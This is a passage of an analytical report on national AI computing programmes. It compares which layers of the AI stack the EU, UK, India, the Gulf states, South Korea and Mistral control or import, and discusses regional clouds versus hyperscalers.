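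None of the public machines now running could train a model that competes with the latest from OpenAI or Anthropic, but they are large enough for other jobs, such as running open models. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for running Kimi K3, a strong open model. That is just over 1% of Isambard-AI, so Britain could run several copies for its hospitals and ministries and leave most of the machine to researchers.

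### Which layers they control and who ran them best

| | Controls now | Still imports |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Sites, public computing centres, system building at Eviden, open models | Nearly all accelerators and much of the software |
| UK | Sites, the operator, decisions on who gets time | Chips, complete systems and most of the models it uses |
| India | Sites, cloud operators, language models, subsidies | All its advanced accelerators, and much of its ordinary cloud |
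| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Land, energy, capital, Arabic models | Chips under American licences, and the best models |
| South Korea | Cloud operators, large models, memory chips | GPUs |
| Mistral in France | The model, the cloud and the finance | GPUs and Nvidia's software |

South Korea has the strongest position in this group, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory that Nvidia's GPUs need. If the United States withheld GPUs, Korea could withhold memory in return. India's government says GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country" (Digital India). It has approved 12 chip projects, and three have begun commercial production, but they make simpler chips or package and test them.

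Regional clouds have been good at installing machines. India's providers had installed more than 17,300 GPUs by mid-June 2025, about three months after the portal opened, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. The IndiaAI Mission's state-owned system, for a government data centre in Delhi, was still on order in August 2026. Bristol took nearly two years to install 5,448 chips, though it also had to construct a building.

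India's pool stayed empty mainly because of the ministry's decisions about who could use it and how long approval took. A hyperscaler running the same scheme would have had the same queue. Its customers would have had more ready-made services around the GPUs, but the state would have had less say over the operator. South Korea's arrangement would be the cleanest test of a regional cloud. Local companies run the machines, while the state owns them, decides who gets them and can move them from a weak project to a better one.

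Hyperscalers had only a small part in these programmes. Oracle had the largest role, as a joint operator of Stargate UAE. Elsewhere, hyperscalers invest separately from the programmes. Amazon and Microsoft plan to invest tens of billions of dollars in India, according to veda.ng, while India's mission had received ₹401 crore (about $45 million) by February 2026. A country that mainly wants more computing within its borders will get it sooner from a hyperscaler or a lab with a large contract. If it wants a say in who uses the machines, it has to own them or pay for time on them in advance, and then find enough users to justify the cost.
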